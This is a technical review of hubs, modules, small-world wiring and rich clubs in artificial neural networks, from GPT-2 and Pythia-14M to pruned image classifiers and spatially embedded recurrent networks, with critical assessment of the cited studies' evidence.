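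incoming weights and bias × α, outgoing weights ÷ α

Suppose a hidden neuron has incoming weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Its strength, the sum of these weights, is 1.4. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias (the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum) by α = 10, and dividing the outgoing weights by α, changes the weights to 3, 4, 0.05 and 0.02. The strength rises to 7.07, although the network behaves exactly as before. A large enough α could make almost any hidden neuron the strongest node in the graph.

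The same trick can make a network look more modular, because a clustering algorithm can easily separate neurons joined by weights close to zero. Filan and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained networks to be modular. So after each training step, they rescaled every hidden neuron so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias had length √2, and adjusted the outgoing weights to match.

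The trick is not exact for GPT-2's neurons, which use a smoother function than ReLU, but attention heads can be rescaled in a similar way. If the weights that determine what a head copies are multiplied by ten and its output weights are divided by ten, the head's output stays the same. Wang's coefficient avoids both problems because it combines a head's matrices before scoring them and then divides by their size.

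The channels of the residual stream are arbitrary in another way. If a two-channel stream holds the vector (10, 0) and a component reads only the first channel, that channel looks like a hub. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes the vector to (7.07, 7.07), and rotating the component's reading weights to match changes them from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The component still reads 10, but the two channels now carry equal amounts.

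*QuaRot* (2024) applies this to whole transformers, rotating the stream to remove extreme values from its channels so that models can run on 4-bit numbers. The rotation does not change the model's output. *ARO* (2026) explains that the same rotation has to apply to the embeddings, every layer and the final output matrix. The rescaling step before each component is compatible with the rotation if it only divides a vector by its overall size, since rotation preserves that size. GPT-2's version also subtracts the average of the channels, which depends on the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes moving this subtraction into the neighbouring weights first.

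Rotating the stream does not mix MLP neurons with one another, because the adjusted reading weights undo the rotation before each neuron applies its nonlinear function. It also does not change the coupling between two components, because it rotates the writing and reading weights together. A hub neuron or hub head can therefore remain a hub after a rotation that removes a hub channel. A concentration of activity in a few channels may still reveal something about how training works, but it is weak evidence that the model's computation depends on a core.

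### A causal graph of Pythia-14M

Links based on ablation avoid the problems of rescaling and rotation because they depend on what components do. *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics* (Rocchetti, 2025) builds such graphs for Pythia-14M, a very small language model with six layers of four heads each, using 143 of the snapshots its developers published from throughout training. The nodes are heads and MLPs, though the results also list the token embedding and some other parts of the attention layers.

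The model read the opening of a Harry Potter novel, which mentions the Dursley family several times, up to the fragment "The Durs". The correct next token is "ley", which the model can find by copying from earlier in the text. For each pair of components in different layers, Rocchetti ran the model normally and recorded the later component's output, then set the earlier component's output to zero and recorded the later one again. If S is the cosine similarity between the two recordings, then

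link weight = 1 − S

and the link counts only if S is below a threshold. Rocchetti used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. If switching off one head reduces another's similarity to 0.6, the link has a weight of 0.4 and appears in the graph for 0.7 but not in the one for 0.5.

During about the first 20,000 training steps, the numbers of active nodes and links rose steeply, most clearly at the higher thresholds, as did the model's score for "ley". The number of active nodes then began to fall. Both counts dropped again between about 60,000 and 80,000 steps, after which the score slowly improved. Density had no clear trend. The weights became more unequal over training, with many weak links and a few very strong ones.

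Rocchetti then looked for components in the top 5% on several measures, using the graph with a threshold of 0.7. Weighted out-degree and in-degree are the total weights of a node's outgoing and incoming links. Closeness is high when a node has short paths to the others. Layers are numbered from 0 to 5.

| Measure | Up to about step 10,000 | 10,000 to 80,000 | After 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-degree | various components | embedding, layer 0 MLP and attention | the same, plus some weaker senders |
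| In-degree | attention heads | a layer 2 head, heads in layers 4 and 5, MLPs in layers 2 and 5 | a new set, including layer 3 heads |
| Closeness | heads in middle layers | MLP and heads in layer 5 | layer 3 MLP, layer 4 heads |

Rocchetti also measured betweenness, which counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. It was zero for most components. The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention output of layer 2 ranked high from early on, while layer 3 attention components replaced several other high-ranking components after about 100,000 steps. Average closeness rose throughout training at every threshold, and Rocchetti concludes that the network became better integrated.

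The stable group of senders is the result most like a connective core, but layer order alone would also put the best-connected senders in the embedding and layer 0. Rocchetti reports no null model that could separate the two explanations. In the early snapshots, other components were also among the top senders, which suggests that layer order doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the top 5% also guarantees a few "hubs" in every snapshot, however little they stand out.

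The path measures are harder to interpret because switching off a component changes everything downstream. If A affects B and B affects C, A can get a link to C even if C reads nothing directly from A. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* notes that a direct link can be tested alone by changing A's contribution only in the input to C. Rocchetti's links mix direct and indirect effects, which makes paths look shorter than they are. Rocchetti also describes components with high closeness, including the layer 5 MLP, as efficient spreaders of information, but that MLP has no later layer to send information to. NetworkX, the software used, measures closeness along incoming paths by default, so these components are probably easy to reach rather than good at spreading information.

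Cosine similarity also ignores size, so it would not detect an ablation that halved another component's output without changing its direction. Rocchetti acknowledges that the study covers one small model and one text, and that setting outputs to zero is only one way to remove a component. Other methods substitute the component's average output or its output on a different text, which keeps the rest of the model closer to its normal state.

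The study gives some evidence of concentration, one feature of a core, since a few links and components came to dominate. Rocchetti did not measure whether the main senders link densely to one another, and did not divide the graph into modules that they could connect. Because the graph is based on a single text, it also can't show whether what they send varies with the input. Repeating the ablations on many texts, and on copies of the model with shuffled weights, would show how much of the hierarchy comes from training.

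## Modules and hubs in the weights of trained networks

Studies that look for modules in a network's weights usually compare the trained network with shuffled copies of itself. Filan and colleagues trained many small image classifiers and tested whether the neurons in each one divide into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Training usually made the networks somewhat more modular, though much of the link weight still ran between modules. Later work on language models has found groups of attention heads and a few hub heads. Nobody seems to have tested whether the hubs form a rich club.

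### How to split a weight graph

A good division puts little weight on the links between modules. Filan and colleagues measure this with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over modules of (weight of links leaving the module / total strength of its nodes)

In the twelve-node example, each module has a total strength of 14, and its hub has two links to other modules. The n-cut is therefore 3 × 2/14, or about 0.43. Dividing this by the number of modules gives one-seventh, the average share of a module's link weight that leads out of it.

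A large graph has too many possible divisions to check them all, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering:

1. Put the link weights in a matrix A and the nodes' strengths on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute I − D⁻¹A, the normalised Laplacian. Given one number per node, this matrix returns the difference between each node's number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
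3. Choose a number of modules, k, and find the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These are lists of numbers that change little between strongly linked nodes.
4. Use each node's k numbers as coordinates, and group nodes that lie close together with a standard algorithm called k-means.
5. Calculate the n-cut of the resulting groups.

For the twelve-node example with k = 3, all the ordinary nodes in a group land on the same point. Each hub lands 57% of the way from the centre to its group's point because its links to the other hubs pull it inwards, but the algorithm still recovers the three groups.

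Whether a network appears more modular than its shuffled copies can depend on k, the number of modules. Filan and colleagues repeated one experiment on 40 pruned networks with different values of k. Most networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled copies when k was 4, 7 or 10, but none did when k was 2.

### Training, pruning and dropout

The first version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10). Pruning then removed 90% of the weights, since pressure to use fewer connections may be one reason why brains are modular. Some networks were also trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. The program divided each network into four modules, and there were ten networks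 of each kind.

| Data | Dropout | Weight leaving modules | Same, after shuffling | Networks more modular than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 50.0% | 51.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 46.0% | 51.0% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 47.0% | 49.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 43.2% | 50.3% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 51.5% | 50.0% | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 46.0% | 49.9% | 9 of 10 |

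In untrained networks the share was between 58% and 61%. Both the trained networks and their shuffled copies look much more modular than the untrained ones. Most of the drop in the share therefore came from having fewer weights and a different spread of weight sizes, and a smaller part came from where training had placed the weights.

The networks trained on photographs without dropout were the main exception. Five of the ten were less modular than all of their shuffled copies. These networks classified only about 42% of test images correctly, but the dropout networks were no more accurate and nearly all passed the test. The effect of dropout was surprising, because dropout should encourage a neuron to spread its weights over many inputs. The paper also describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

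The 2021 study used twelve modules and 50 shuffles, and tested more kinds of network. In digit networks trained with both pruning and dropout, about 70% of a module's link weight still led out of it. The results depended heavily on the training method. In pruned digit networks trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights, 84% of the weight left the modules, compared with 23% after shuffling. After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same filters everywhere, was more modular than all of its shuffles.

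Filan and colleagues also tested six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. All six were more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but the effect was small, with n-cuts only 1% to 7% below the average for the shuffled copies.

Modules seem to develop as a network learns, even if it only memorises random labels. The networks learned nothing from 60,000 random images with random labels, and became no more modular than versions of themselves with shuffled weights. With only 3,000 random images, they could memorise the labels, and each of the ten networks trained without dropout became more modular than all of its shuffled versions. A module in the weights therefore need not correspond to any natural division of the task.

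Some tasks encourage modules. Compared with shuffled versions of themselves, networks trained to add two digits shown side by side were more modular than networks trained to name a single digit shown twice. Filan and colleagues had expected this, because separate groups of neurons could each process one of the two digits being added. They also expected a network that learned both to read digits and to count lines to be more modular than one that learned either task alone, but it was not.

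The starting weights can affect how modular a trained network is more than the task does. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training, then strengthened the links between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. After training and pruning, links between modules carried 48% of the weight in the digit networks, compared with 74% with ordinary starting weights, and accuracy was almost the same. A much more modular network can therefore do this task about as well, but ordinary training does not produce one.

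### Modules and hubs in language models

All of these networks classify images. For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Wang's graph of GPT-2 small. The graph links two attention heads when one writes in directions that the other reads. A standard module-finding algorithm divided the heads into five modules, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers, and the results were stable across ten runs.

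The division has a Q of 0.283. By Guimerà and colleagues' approximation, a random graph with as many nodes and links would reach about 0.22, so the score alone is weak evidence of modules. An ablation gives better evidence. One module of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better it predicted the second block than the first.

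Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement. Fixing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9%. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the module includes other heads that help with copying or can take over when the main ones fail. Wang repeated the ablation on other models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

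This module behaves like a specialist rather than a connective core, which would have to link specialists. Wang did not test what the other four modules do.

The same graph has candidate hubs. Heads in the first two layers mostly broadcast, meaning that many later heads read from them, while heads in the middle and later layers mostly receive. Layer order must explain some of this, as it does in any graph of a transformer, but it can't explain which later heads the first layer reaches. First-layer heads align strongly with heads in the last two layers and with the final output matrix, but less than expected by chance with heads in the next seven layers, so they seem to send much of their output past the middle of the network.

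*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) looks for hubs in the same model by comparing the sets of directions that heads use. It ranks a head highly if that head is the best match for many earlier heads or many later heads. One head in the fifth layer stood out as a hub. It is an identity head, which attends almost entirely to the current token, and many other identity heads also ranked highly. Identity heads can transform the information at a position but move almost none between positions, so a head may be well connected in the weights and still do little to combine information from different parts of a text.

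Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, built a less direct graph for three models of the Llama family. They pruned the models to find which components mattered for which test questions, labelled the questions with the skills they require, and linked components that served similar skills. The components formed groups, each with its own mix of skills. They also grouped the skills in the same way, but those groups did not match standard categories such as memory or language.

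Training only the group of components associated with a skill changed the weights more than training a random set of the same size, but gave no clear gain in accuracy. Training every component worked best. Components in the same group matter for similar questions, but there is little sign that the groups work as separate units. Because the graph links components by shared skills, it also can't show whether information passes between them.

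### The Dragon Hatchling

The most brain-like weight graph comes from BDH, a language model design that differs from an ordinary transformer. The company Pathway developed it, and *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes it. One matrix compresses the activity of the model's neurons into a much shorter list of numbers, and two others each expand that list back to one number per neuron. Multiplying the first matrix by one of the others gives a weight from every neuron to every neuron.

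All layers of BDH use the same weights, so its neurons form one population and any neuron can link to any other. Layer order therefore can't create apparent hubs the way it can in a transformer.

The model that Kosowski and colleagues analysed has 24 million parameters and 32,768 neurons in four equal blocks. They examined the connections within one block of 8,192 neurons, which they chose as representative. They kept 46,820 of the roughly 67 million possible connections (0.07%), an average of about six outgoing connections per neuron. These had weights of at least 1.2, the threshold at which large positive weights begin to stand out from the noise that compression creates.

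The resulting graph has a heavy-tailed degree distribution: a few neurons have far more connections than most. It is also modular, and its modularity stayed almost constant when Kosowski and colleagues lowered the cut-off until the graph had over a million connections. In random graphs, and in graphs made by multiplying random matrices of the same shape, modularity quickly fell to zero. The comparison with random matrices is more useful because it suggests that the modules come from training and not from the compression alone.

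The evidence for a core is much weaker. Kosowski and colleagues see hints of a dense centre and a sparser periphery in a picture of the graph, but they do not test whether the hubs link to one another more than expected from their degrees, or whether the hubs connect different modules. The block is also a favourable example, because in each of five trained models, about a quarter of the blocks of connections did not fit the expected pattern. The analysis leaves out those that seemed to carry mainly inhibitory signals.

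These results also come from the model's developer, which wanted this kind of structure. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) states that the modules appear spontaneously during training, but also that the graph has the properties "the model was designed to develop". These claims are compatible because a design can favour modules without fixing which neurons belong to them. The article also gives the model 8,192 neurons, but in the original paper that is the size of the block, not of the model. BDH shows that training can produce hubs and modules in a suitable design, but this is weak evidence about transformers.

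### The missing rich-club measurements

No published study appears to report a rich-club coefficient for the weights of a network trained by gradient descent. One obstacle is that the ordinary coefficient counts links, and weight graphs often contain nearly every possible link. *On the rich-club effect in dense and weighted networks* (2008) points out that if every node links to every other, rewiring that preserves degrees can't change the graph. The normalised coefficient is then always 1, however unequal the weights.

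A weighted rich club avoids this problem. *A Unifying Framework for Measuring Weighted Rich Clubs* (2014) defines it as a set of prominent nodes that have more of their weight on links to one another than expected. For a neural network, the random graphs would have to preserve each node's strength as well as the layers.

The nearest measurement comes from a simulation of brain tissue. *Cortical Circuits from Scratch* (2017) describes networks of spiking neurons that organise their own connections. The excitatory neurons formed robust rich clubs, based on rich-club coefficients compared with those of 100 rewired graphs that preserved every neuron's degree. When inhibitory neurons were included, a sizeable minority of the 40 networks had no rich club as measured by outgoing or total connections, but still had a strong one as measured by incoming connections.

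Wang and Wang (2023), in *A Versatile Hub Model For Efficient Information Propagation And Feature Selection*, built highly connected hubs into a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back to one another, and trained only its output layer. The hubs improved the network's predictions, but the internal weights never changed, so the experiment can't show whether training would create hubs.

For a transformer, the measurement could start from Wang's graph of GPT-2 heads, which is sparse enough for the ordinary rich-club coefficient. The random graphs would need to preserve each head's number of incoming and outgoing links, allow links only from earlier layers to later ones, and keep the same mix of distances between linked layers. If the broadcasting heads in the first two layers were the only hubs, they could hardly form a rich club, because heads in the same layer can't link to each other.

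## Clustering, path length and accuracy in networks wired by design

Measuring a trained network can reveal modules or hubs, but not whether they help it do its task. To test that, researchers can train many networks, each with different wiring fixed in advance, and compare their accuracy. In *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, Stier (2024) asks whether structure matters or designers can choose it arbitrarily. It seems to matter slightly in image classifiers, where moderately clustered wiring with fairly short paths often gives higher accuracy than full wiring, though wider layers may explain much of the gain.

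### Randomly wired networks

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, used random graphs to wire image classifiers. Each node adds up its inputs using learned weights, applies a convolutional filter and sends the result along all its outgoing links. The links need almost no computation, so networks with different wiring take about the same amount of computation to run.

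The graphs had 32 nodes and came from three generators. One places every link at random. The Barabási–Albert generator attaches new nodes mostly to well-connected ones, which creates hubs. The Watts–Strogatz generator links each node to its neighbours on a ring and then rewires some of the links at random, which can create a small-world graph.

The best Watts–Strogatz networks averaged 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network, and 78.4% for ResNeXt-50, a newer one. The Watts–Strogatz networks needed about as much computation as ResNet-50 but had about 25% more weights.

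The best setting rewired three-quarters of the links, which removes nearly all the extra clustering, so its result is not good evidence for small-world wiring. Among smaller networks, that setting averaged 73.8%, and the other two generators also had settings above 73%. The Barabási–Albert generator produced one poor result, 70.7%, but those graphs had only 31 links, fewer than half as many as the best graphs.

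Xie and colleagues also removed single nodes from the trained networks. In the Watts–Strogatz networks, accuracy fell further when the removed node had more outgoing links. Hubs therefore mattered more for accuracy than other nodes, but a test with only one task can't show whether removing them harmed the integration of information in particular.

### The relational graph

Since layered networks contain no triangles, You, Leskovec and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure of Neural Networks*, measure clustering on what they call a relational graph instead. Each node stands for one group of neurons in every layer. A link between two nodes means that each group sends its output to the other group in the next layer. Every group also feeds its own successor. Each layer is then one round of message exchange:

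x_i (next layer) = σ( sum of W_ij x_j over i itself and its neighbours j )

Here x_j is the list of outputs from group j, W_ij holds the trained weights from group j to group i, and σ is a nonlinear function. The weights differ from layer to layer, but the graph stays the same.

Suppose each layer has 64 neurons in four groups of 16, called A, B, C and D, and the graph has the links A–B, A–C, A–D and B–C.

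| Group in the next layer | Reads from |
|---|---|
| A | A, B, C and D |
| B | A, B and C |
| C | A, B and C |
| D | A and D |

Information from B takes two layers to reach D because it has to go through A. The graph's average clustering is 0.58 and its average path length is 1.33. Adding the two missing links, B–D and C–D, would make the graph complete. Every neuron would then receive input from every neuron in the previous layer, as in an ordinary MLP. In convolutional networks, the groups consist of channels, the filtered versions of the image that a layer produces.

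A sparse graph needs less computation than a complete one. To make the comparison fair, You and colleagues widened the layers of each sparse network until its computation was within 0.5% of the complete network's. In the example, the graph keeps 3,072 of the 4,096 possible weights between two layers, so each layer could grow from 64 to about 74 neurons.

### The region that beat the complete graph

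Jiaxuan You and colleagues generated 2.7 million graphs of 64 nodes with a more flexible version of the Watts–Strogatz generator. They kept 3,942, spread across the possible combinations of clustering and path length. They turned each into a five-layer MLP and trained it five times on CIFAR-10's small photographs. For the harder ImageNet task, they tested about 50 graphs in each of five convolutional architectures.

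The best graphs beat the complete graph by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.5 to 1.2 points on ImageNet. When either clustering or path length was held in a narrow range, the error was usually lowest at middling values of the other. Jiaxuan You and colleagues divided the graphs into 52 cells by clustering and path length, then drew a rectangle around the cells that were not significantly worse than the best one. They call this area the "sweet spot".

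| Wiring | Clustering | Path length | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33.34% |
| Best region for the five-layer MLP | 0.10–0.50 | 1.82–2.75 | – |
| Best region across architectures | 0.43–0.50 | 1.82–2.28 | 32.50% |
| Best single graph | 0.45 | 2.48 | 32.05% |
| Cat cortex | 0.55 | 1.81 | 33.01% |
| Macaque visual cortex | 0.53 | 1.73 | 32.78% |
| Macaque whole cortex | 0.46 | 2.38 | 32.77% |

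The best single graph exaggerates the benefit, since the lowest error among thousands of graphs is partly luck. The 0.8-point advantage of the region shared across architectures is a fairer estimate. The pattern is more than noise, because cells that did well as MLPs on CIFAR-10 also tended to do well as a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.66.

The last three rows are MLPs that You and colleagues wired like animal brains. All three have lower error than the complete graph, but the cat network's advantage of 0.33 points is smaller than the ±0.36 they give for the complete graph's error. They describe the best artificial graph as surprisingly similar to these brains, but none of the three brain graphs lies inside the region shared across architectures, and very different graphs can have the same clustering and path length.

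### Why the sparse graphs did better

You et al. chose the wiring, so the differences in accuracy come from the wiring or from something that changed with it. It is harder to tell which property matters. Graphs with longer paths usually have fewer links, and matching computation across networks gave those networks wider layers. Error also had a U-shaped relationship with other measures, including average degree.

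Width alone can produce gains of this size. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, widened a ResNet-18 and kept its total at 11.7 million weights by deleting weights at random before training. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.7%. An equally wide network with all its 90.7 million weights reached 70.9%. Random wiring in a wider network gave a bigger improvement than any that You and colleagues found on ImageNet, though in a different architecture.

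Some results from You and colleagues also suggest that extra clustering isn't essential. A random graph with 64 nodes and an average degree of 8 has a clustering of about 0.13 and a path length of about 2.2, which puts it inside the best region for the five-layer MLP. The region shared across architectures is better evidence for small-world wiring, because its clustering is well above that of random graphs with similar path lengths. The experiment provides little evidence about hubs, since the generator gives most nodes similar numbers of links.

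The advantage also depends on the network and the task:

- With three-layer MLPs, the ranking of the graphs reversed. These networks have only one round of message exchange, so groups without a direct link can't share information.
- With 11-layer MLPs, You and colleagues found no best region.
- With a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the complete graph beat most sparse ones. When they cut the network's width from 64 channels to 16, sparse graphs won again.

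You and colleagues suggest that a large network with an easy task can learn a good structure by itself, so the initial wiring matters less. To look for this, they trained an ordinary five-layer MLP and turned its strongest weights into a relational graph. The graph looked random before training and moved towards the best region during training, but did not reach it. Training may therefore favour this kind of structure, but they did not compare the result with shuffled weights.

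Later studies have found related correlations, but they don't settle the question. *Graph-based Neural Architecture Search with Operation Embeddings* (2021) reports that clustering and path length correlate with the performance of candidate architectures. It counts the distance between two nodes as zero if no path joins them, so disconnected pairs lower the average path length.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified and Biologically-Plausible Relational Graph Representation of Vision Transformers*, extended the idea to 21 transformers and related models that other researchers had already trained on images. The nodes in their graphs are patches of the image, and the links come from the models' trained weights or fixed design. On two datasets, the best models had a clustering of about 0.84 and a path length of about 1.3, far from the region You and colleagues found. On a third, much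 smaller dataset, the relationship was linear, with no best region in the middle.

The models also differed in size, design and training data, any of which could explain the correlation. Chen and colleagues conclude that vision transformers resemble the brains of rats, cats and macaques, while MLPs and convolutional networks resemble those of worms. But You and colleagues had likened their best MLP to the brains of cats and macaques, so these resemblances seem to depend heavily on how researchers build and compare the graphs.

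### Sparse training in language models

More recent work lets the wiring change during training. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs*, train language models that have the LLaMA design but only a fraction of the usual weights. Every 100 steps, their method removes 10% of the links, mostly weak ones, and adds the same number elsewhere. Within a layer's weights, two unlinked neurons on opposite sides can be joined by a path of three links. The method uses these paths to score each missing link:

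score = sum over neurons on the paths of (1 + internal links) / (1 + external links)

Internal links stay within the group of neurons on these paths, and external links leave it. A high score means the two neurons already belong to a tightly linked group. The method then picks new links at random, favoring pairs with higher scores. It doesn't use the model's errors to choose them, although ordinary training still sets their weights.

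The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. The random method also removes weak links but adds new ones at random.

| Model size | Weights kept | Full network | Random regrowth | Guided regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 30% | 26.56 | 31.77 | 28.12 |
| 60 million | 5% | 26.56 | 39.70 | 36.47 |
| 130 million | 30% | 19.27 | 20.82 | 20.10 |
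| 130 million | 5% | 19.27 | 28.37 | 26.45 |
| 1 billion | 30% | 14.62 | 16.37 | 14.53 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 14.62 | – | 18.93 |

A second version starts with half the weights and gradually removes more. It improved the last result from 18.93 to 16.51. In translation, with 5% of the weights, this version did slightly better than the full network on two smaller datasets but worse on a larger one.

The title's claim that sparse models "perform as fully connected" has little evidence behind it for language models. Only the one-billion-parameter model with 30% of its weights beat the full network, and only by 0.09. Zhang and colleagues trained the sparse version at more than seven times the full network's learning rate, and gave only the sparse version repeated warm-up periods. Better tuning of the full network might easily reverse this difference. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the 130-million-parameter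 comparison with more precise arithmetic, the full network scored 17.07 and the sparse one 17.99.

Sparsity alone doesn't explain the results, because random regrowth did worse than the full network in every comparison in the table. Guided regrowth consistently did better than random regrowth, but the two methods also differ in their starting wiring and in how they choose links to remove. A shorter test on the smallest model changed only the regrowth rule, and guided regrowth again did better. The difference was larger in an MLP trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of its weights, where guided regrowth reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for random regrowth and 62.9% for the full network.

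Image classifiers that started with hub-rich wiring did worse than those that started with small-world wiring, even after Zhang and colleagues spread the links evenly over the inputs and lined up the hubs of successive layers. They note that sparse networks tend to develop hubs during training anyway. One of their explanations is that a generator may put hubs on unimportant inputs, whereas training can put them on better ones.

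In the LLaMA models, the starting wiring hardly mattered. With 30% of the weights, the 130-million-parameter model scored 20.24 when it started with only local links, which do not form a small world, and 20.10 at best when some links were more random. Zhang and colleagues did not try fully random starting wiring in this comparison. The method also had plenty of time to replace the original links, since over 90% of all possible links existed at some point during training at this density. They report no clustering, path length or hub measurements for the finished language models, so the benefit of guided regrowth can't yet be attributed to small-world structure or hubs.

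## Networks that pay for the length of their connections

Long connections in the brain take up space, use energy and delay signals, a constraint that none of the networks in the previous section had. This constraint favours short connections, but distant regions still have to communicate.

A ring of 100 neurons shows the trade-off between total connection length and path length. If each neuron links to its two nearest neighbours on either side, the 200 links have a total length of 300 steps round the ring, and the average path between two neurons is 12.9 links. If the same number of links join random pairs, the average path falls to about 3.3, but the total length rises to about 5,050. Replacing just ten of the short links with random ones roughly halves the average path, while the total length rises to only about 540. This makes a small-world network, with local clusters and a few long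 shortcuts. According to *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025), brains have a similar compromise, with wiring that is longer than the minimum but much shorter than the maximum.

If the need to limit wiring helps explain the structure of brains, training an artificial network with a penalty on the length of its connections should produce similar structure.

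### A penalty on weight, distance and communication

Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues tried this in a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They gave the neurons of a recurrent network fixed positions in a box and called the result a spatially embedded recurrent network. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, set out the method and applied it to thousands of networks. Akarca and Achterberg led that study too. Training minimises

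loss = task error + γ × sum over connections of |w × d × c|

where w is a connection's weight, d is the distance between its two neurons, c is their communicability and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The control networks have an ordinary L1 penalty, which adds up |w| alone.

Communicability measures how easily signals can pass between two neurons by any route, with short routes counting most. To calculate it, divide each weight by the square root of the product of its two neurons' strengths, and put the results in a matrix A. The communicabilities are the entries of

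C = e^A = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

For example, suppose three neurons form a triangle, each pair is joined by a connection of weight 0.5, and two of the neurons are five units apart. Each neuron has a strength of 1, so the scaled weights are also 0.5. For the two neurons five units apart, the direct route contributes 0.5 to c, the route through the third neuron contributes 0.5²/2 = 0.125, and longer routes that double back contribute about 0.08. The total c is about 0.70, so the penalty on their connection is 0.5 × 5 × 0.70, or about 1.8.

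If the two neurons were only one unit apart, the penalty would be 0.35. If they were still five units apart but belonged to a ring of six neurons instead of a triangle, they would have no neighbour in common, so communicability would fall to 0.57 and the penalty to 1.4. The L1 penalty would be 0.5 in all of these cases. Training therefore tends to remove long connections unless they help with the task, and the penalty on a long connection is smaller if it doesn't duplicate another route.

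### What the penalty produced

Sheeran and colleagues trained networks of 100 neurons, arranged in a 5 × 5 × 4 grid, on the same task as the 2023 paper. The network receives the location of a goal, in one of four corners, for 20 time steps and has to store it for another 10. It then receives two possible moves for 20 steps and has to pick the one that ends closer to the goal. They trained 1,000 networks with the full penalty, 1,000 with the L1 penalty, 1,000 with L1 plus only distance, and 1,000 with L1 plus only communicability. They present results for networks that reached over 90% accuracy; guessing would give 25%.

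Modularity rose during training with either the L1 penalty or the full penalty, but ended higher with the full one. The same happened in networks of spiking neurons that learned to recognise spoken digits. Modules can therefore form without a distance penalty, and *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) produces them with a penalty based on noise. The distance penalty mainly makes the network's structure more predictable, because strong weights end up on short connections.

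That preference for short connections may weaken as a network learns its task. In an example network from Sheeran and colleagues, the correlation between a connection's length and its share of the weight went from −0.43 halfway through training to −0.28 at the end. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes a similar sequence in networks with the geometry of a real brain. The networks first adapted to the geometry, then partly lost this adaptation as they learned the task.

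The University of Cambridge's announcement of the 2023 study describes neurons that each responded to a mixture of the task's features, such as several different locations, rather than to a single item. Sheeran and colleagues add that activity in these networks formed spatially organised patterns. The university also reports that the networks developed hubs, which passed information across the network, but gives no figures.

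This task gives a network little need for a connective core. Every neuron receives the input and contributes to the output, so no information has to cross the box. *Cortically Embedded RNNs* (2025) describes a more demanding design that places units at the positions of real cortical areas in macaques and humans. Sensory activity has to travel across the cortex to the frontal eye fields, and the penalty on each connection depends on its length along the cortical surface. Connector hubs would be much more useful in such a network.

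### Hubs without a core

In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) give more detailed evidence about hubs. They trained networks of 312 neurons on the goal task and two others, using eleven combinations of positions, penalties and starting weights. Some networks had neurons at the positions of real neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and some of these also started with weights based on how strongly the activity of those real neurons correlated.

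The table shows five of the combinations. Assortativity is the correlation between the numbers of connections of the two neurons joined by a link. It is positive if hubs tend to link to other hubs, and negative if they tend to link to poorly connected neurons. Guessing would give about 25% on the first task and 50% on the others.

| Positions | Starting weights | Penalty | Accuracy on the three tasks | Small-world index | Assortativity |
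|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | random | weight only | 63%, 50%, 50% | about 1 | about 0 |
| grid | random | weight × distance × communicability | 62%, 50%, 50% | 1.5–2.5 | positive on the last two tasks |
| mouse | random | weight × distance × communicability | 63%, 81%, 94% | 1.5–2.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| mouse | from mouse activity | weight × distance × communicability | 92%, 87%, 95% | 1.5–2.5 | negative |
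| mouse | from mouse activity | weight × distance, plus a separate communicability term | 99%, 88%, 95% | about 1 | negative |

The grid networks have the same kind of penalty as the 2023 networks. They learned nothing useful on the last two tasks, yet they were small-world and their hubs linked to one another. The penalty can evidently create this structure even when a network doesn't learn its task. But the grid networks aren't a close replication, since Sheeran and colleagues trained networks with this penalty to over 90% on the goal task.

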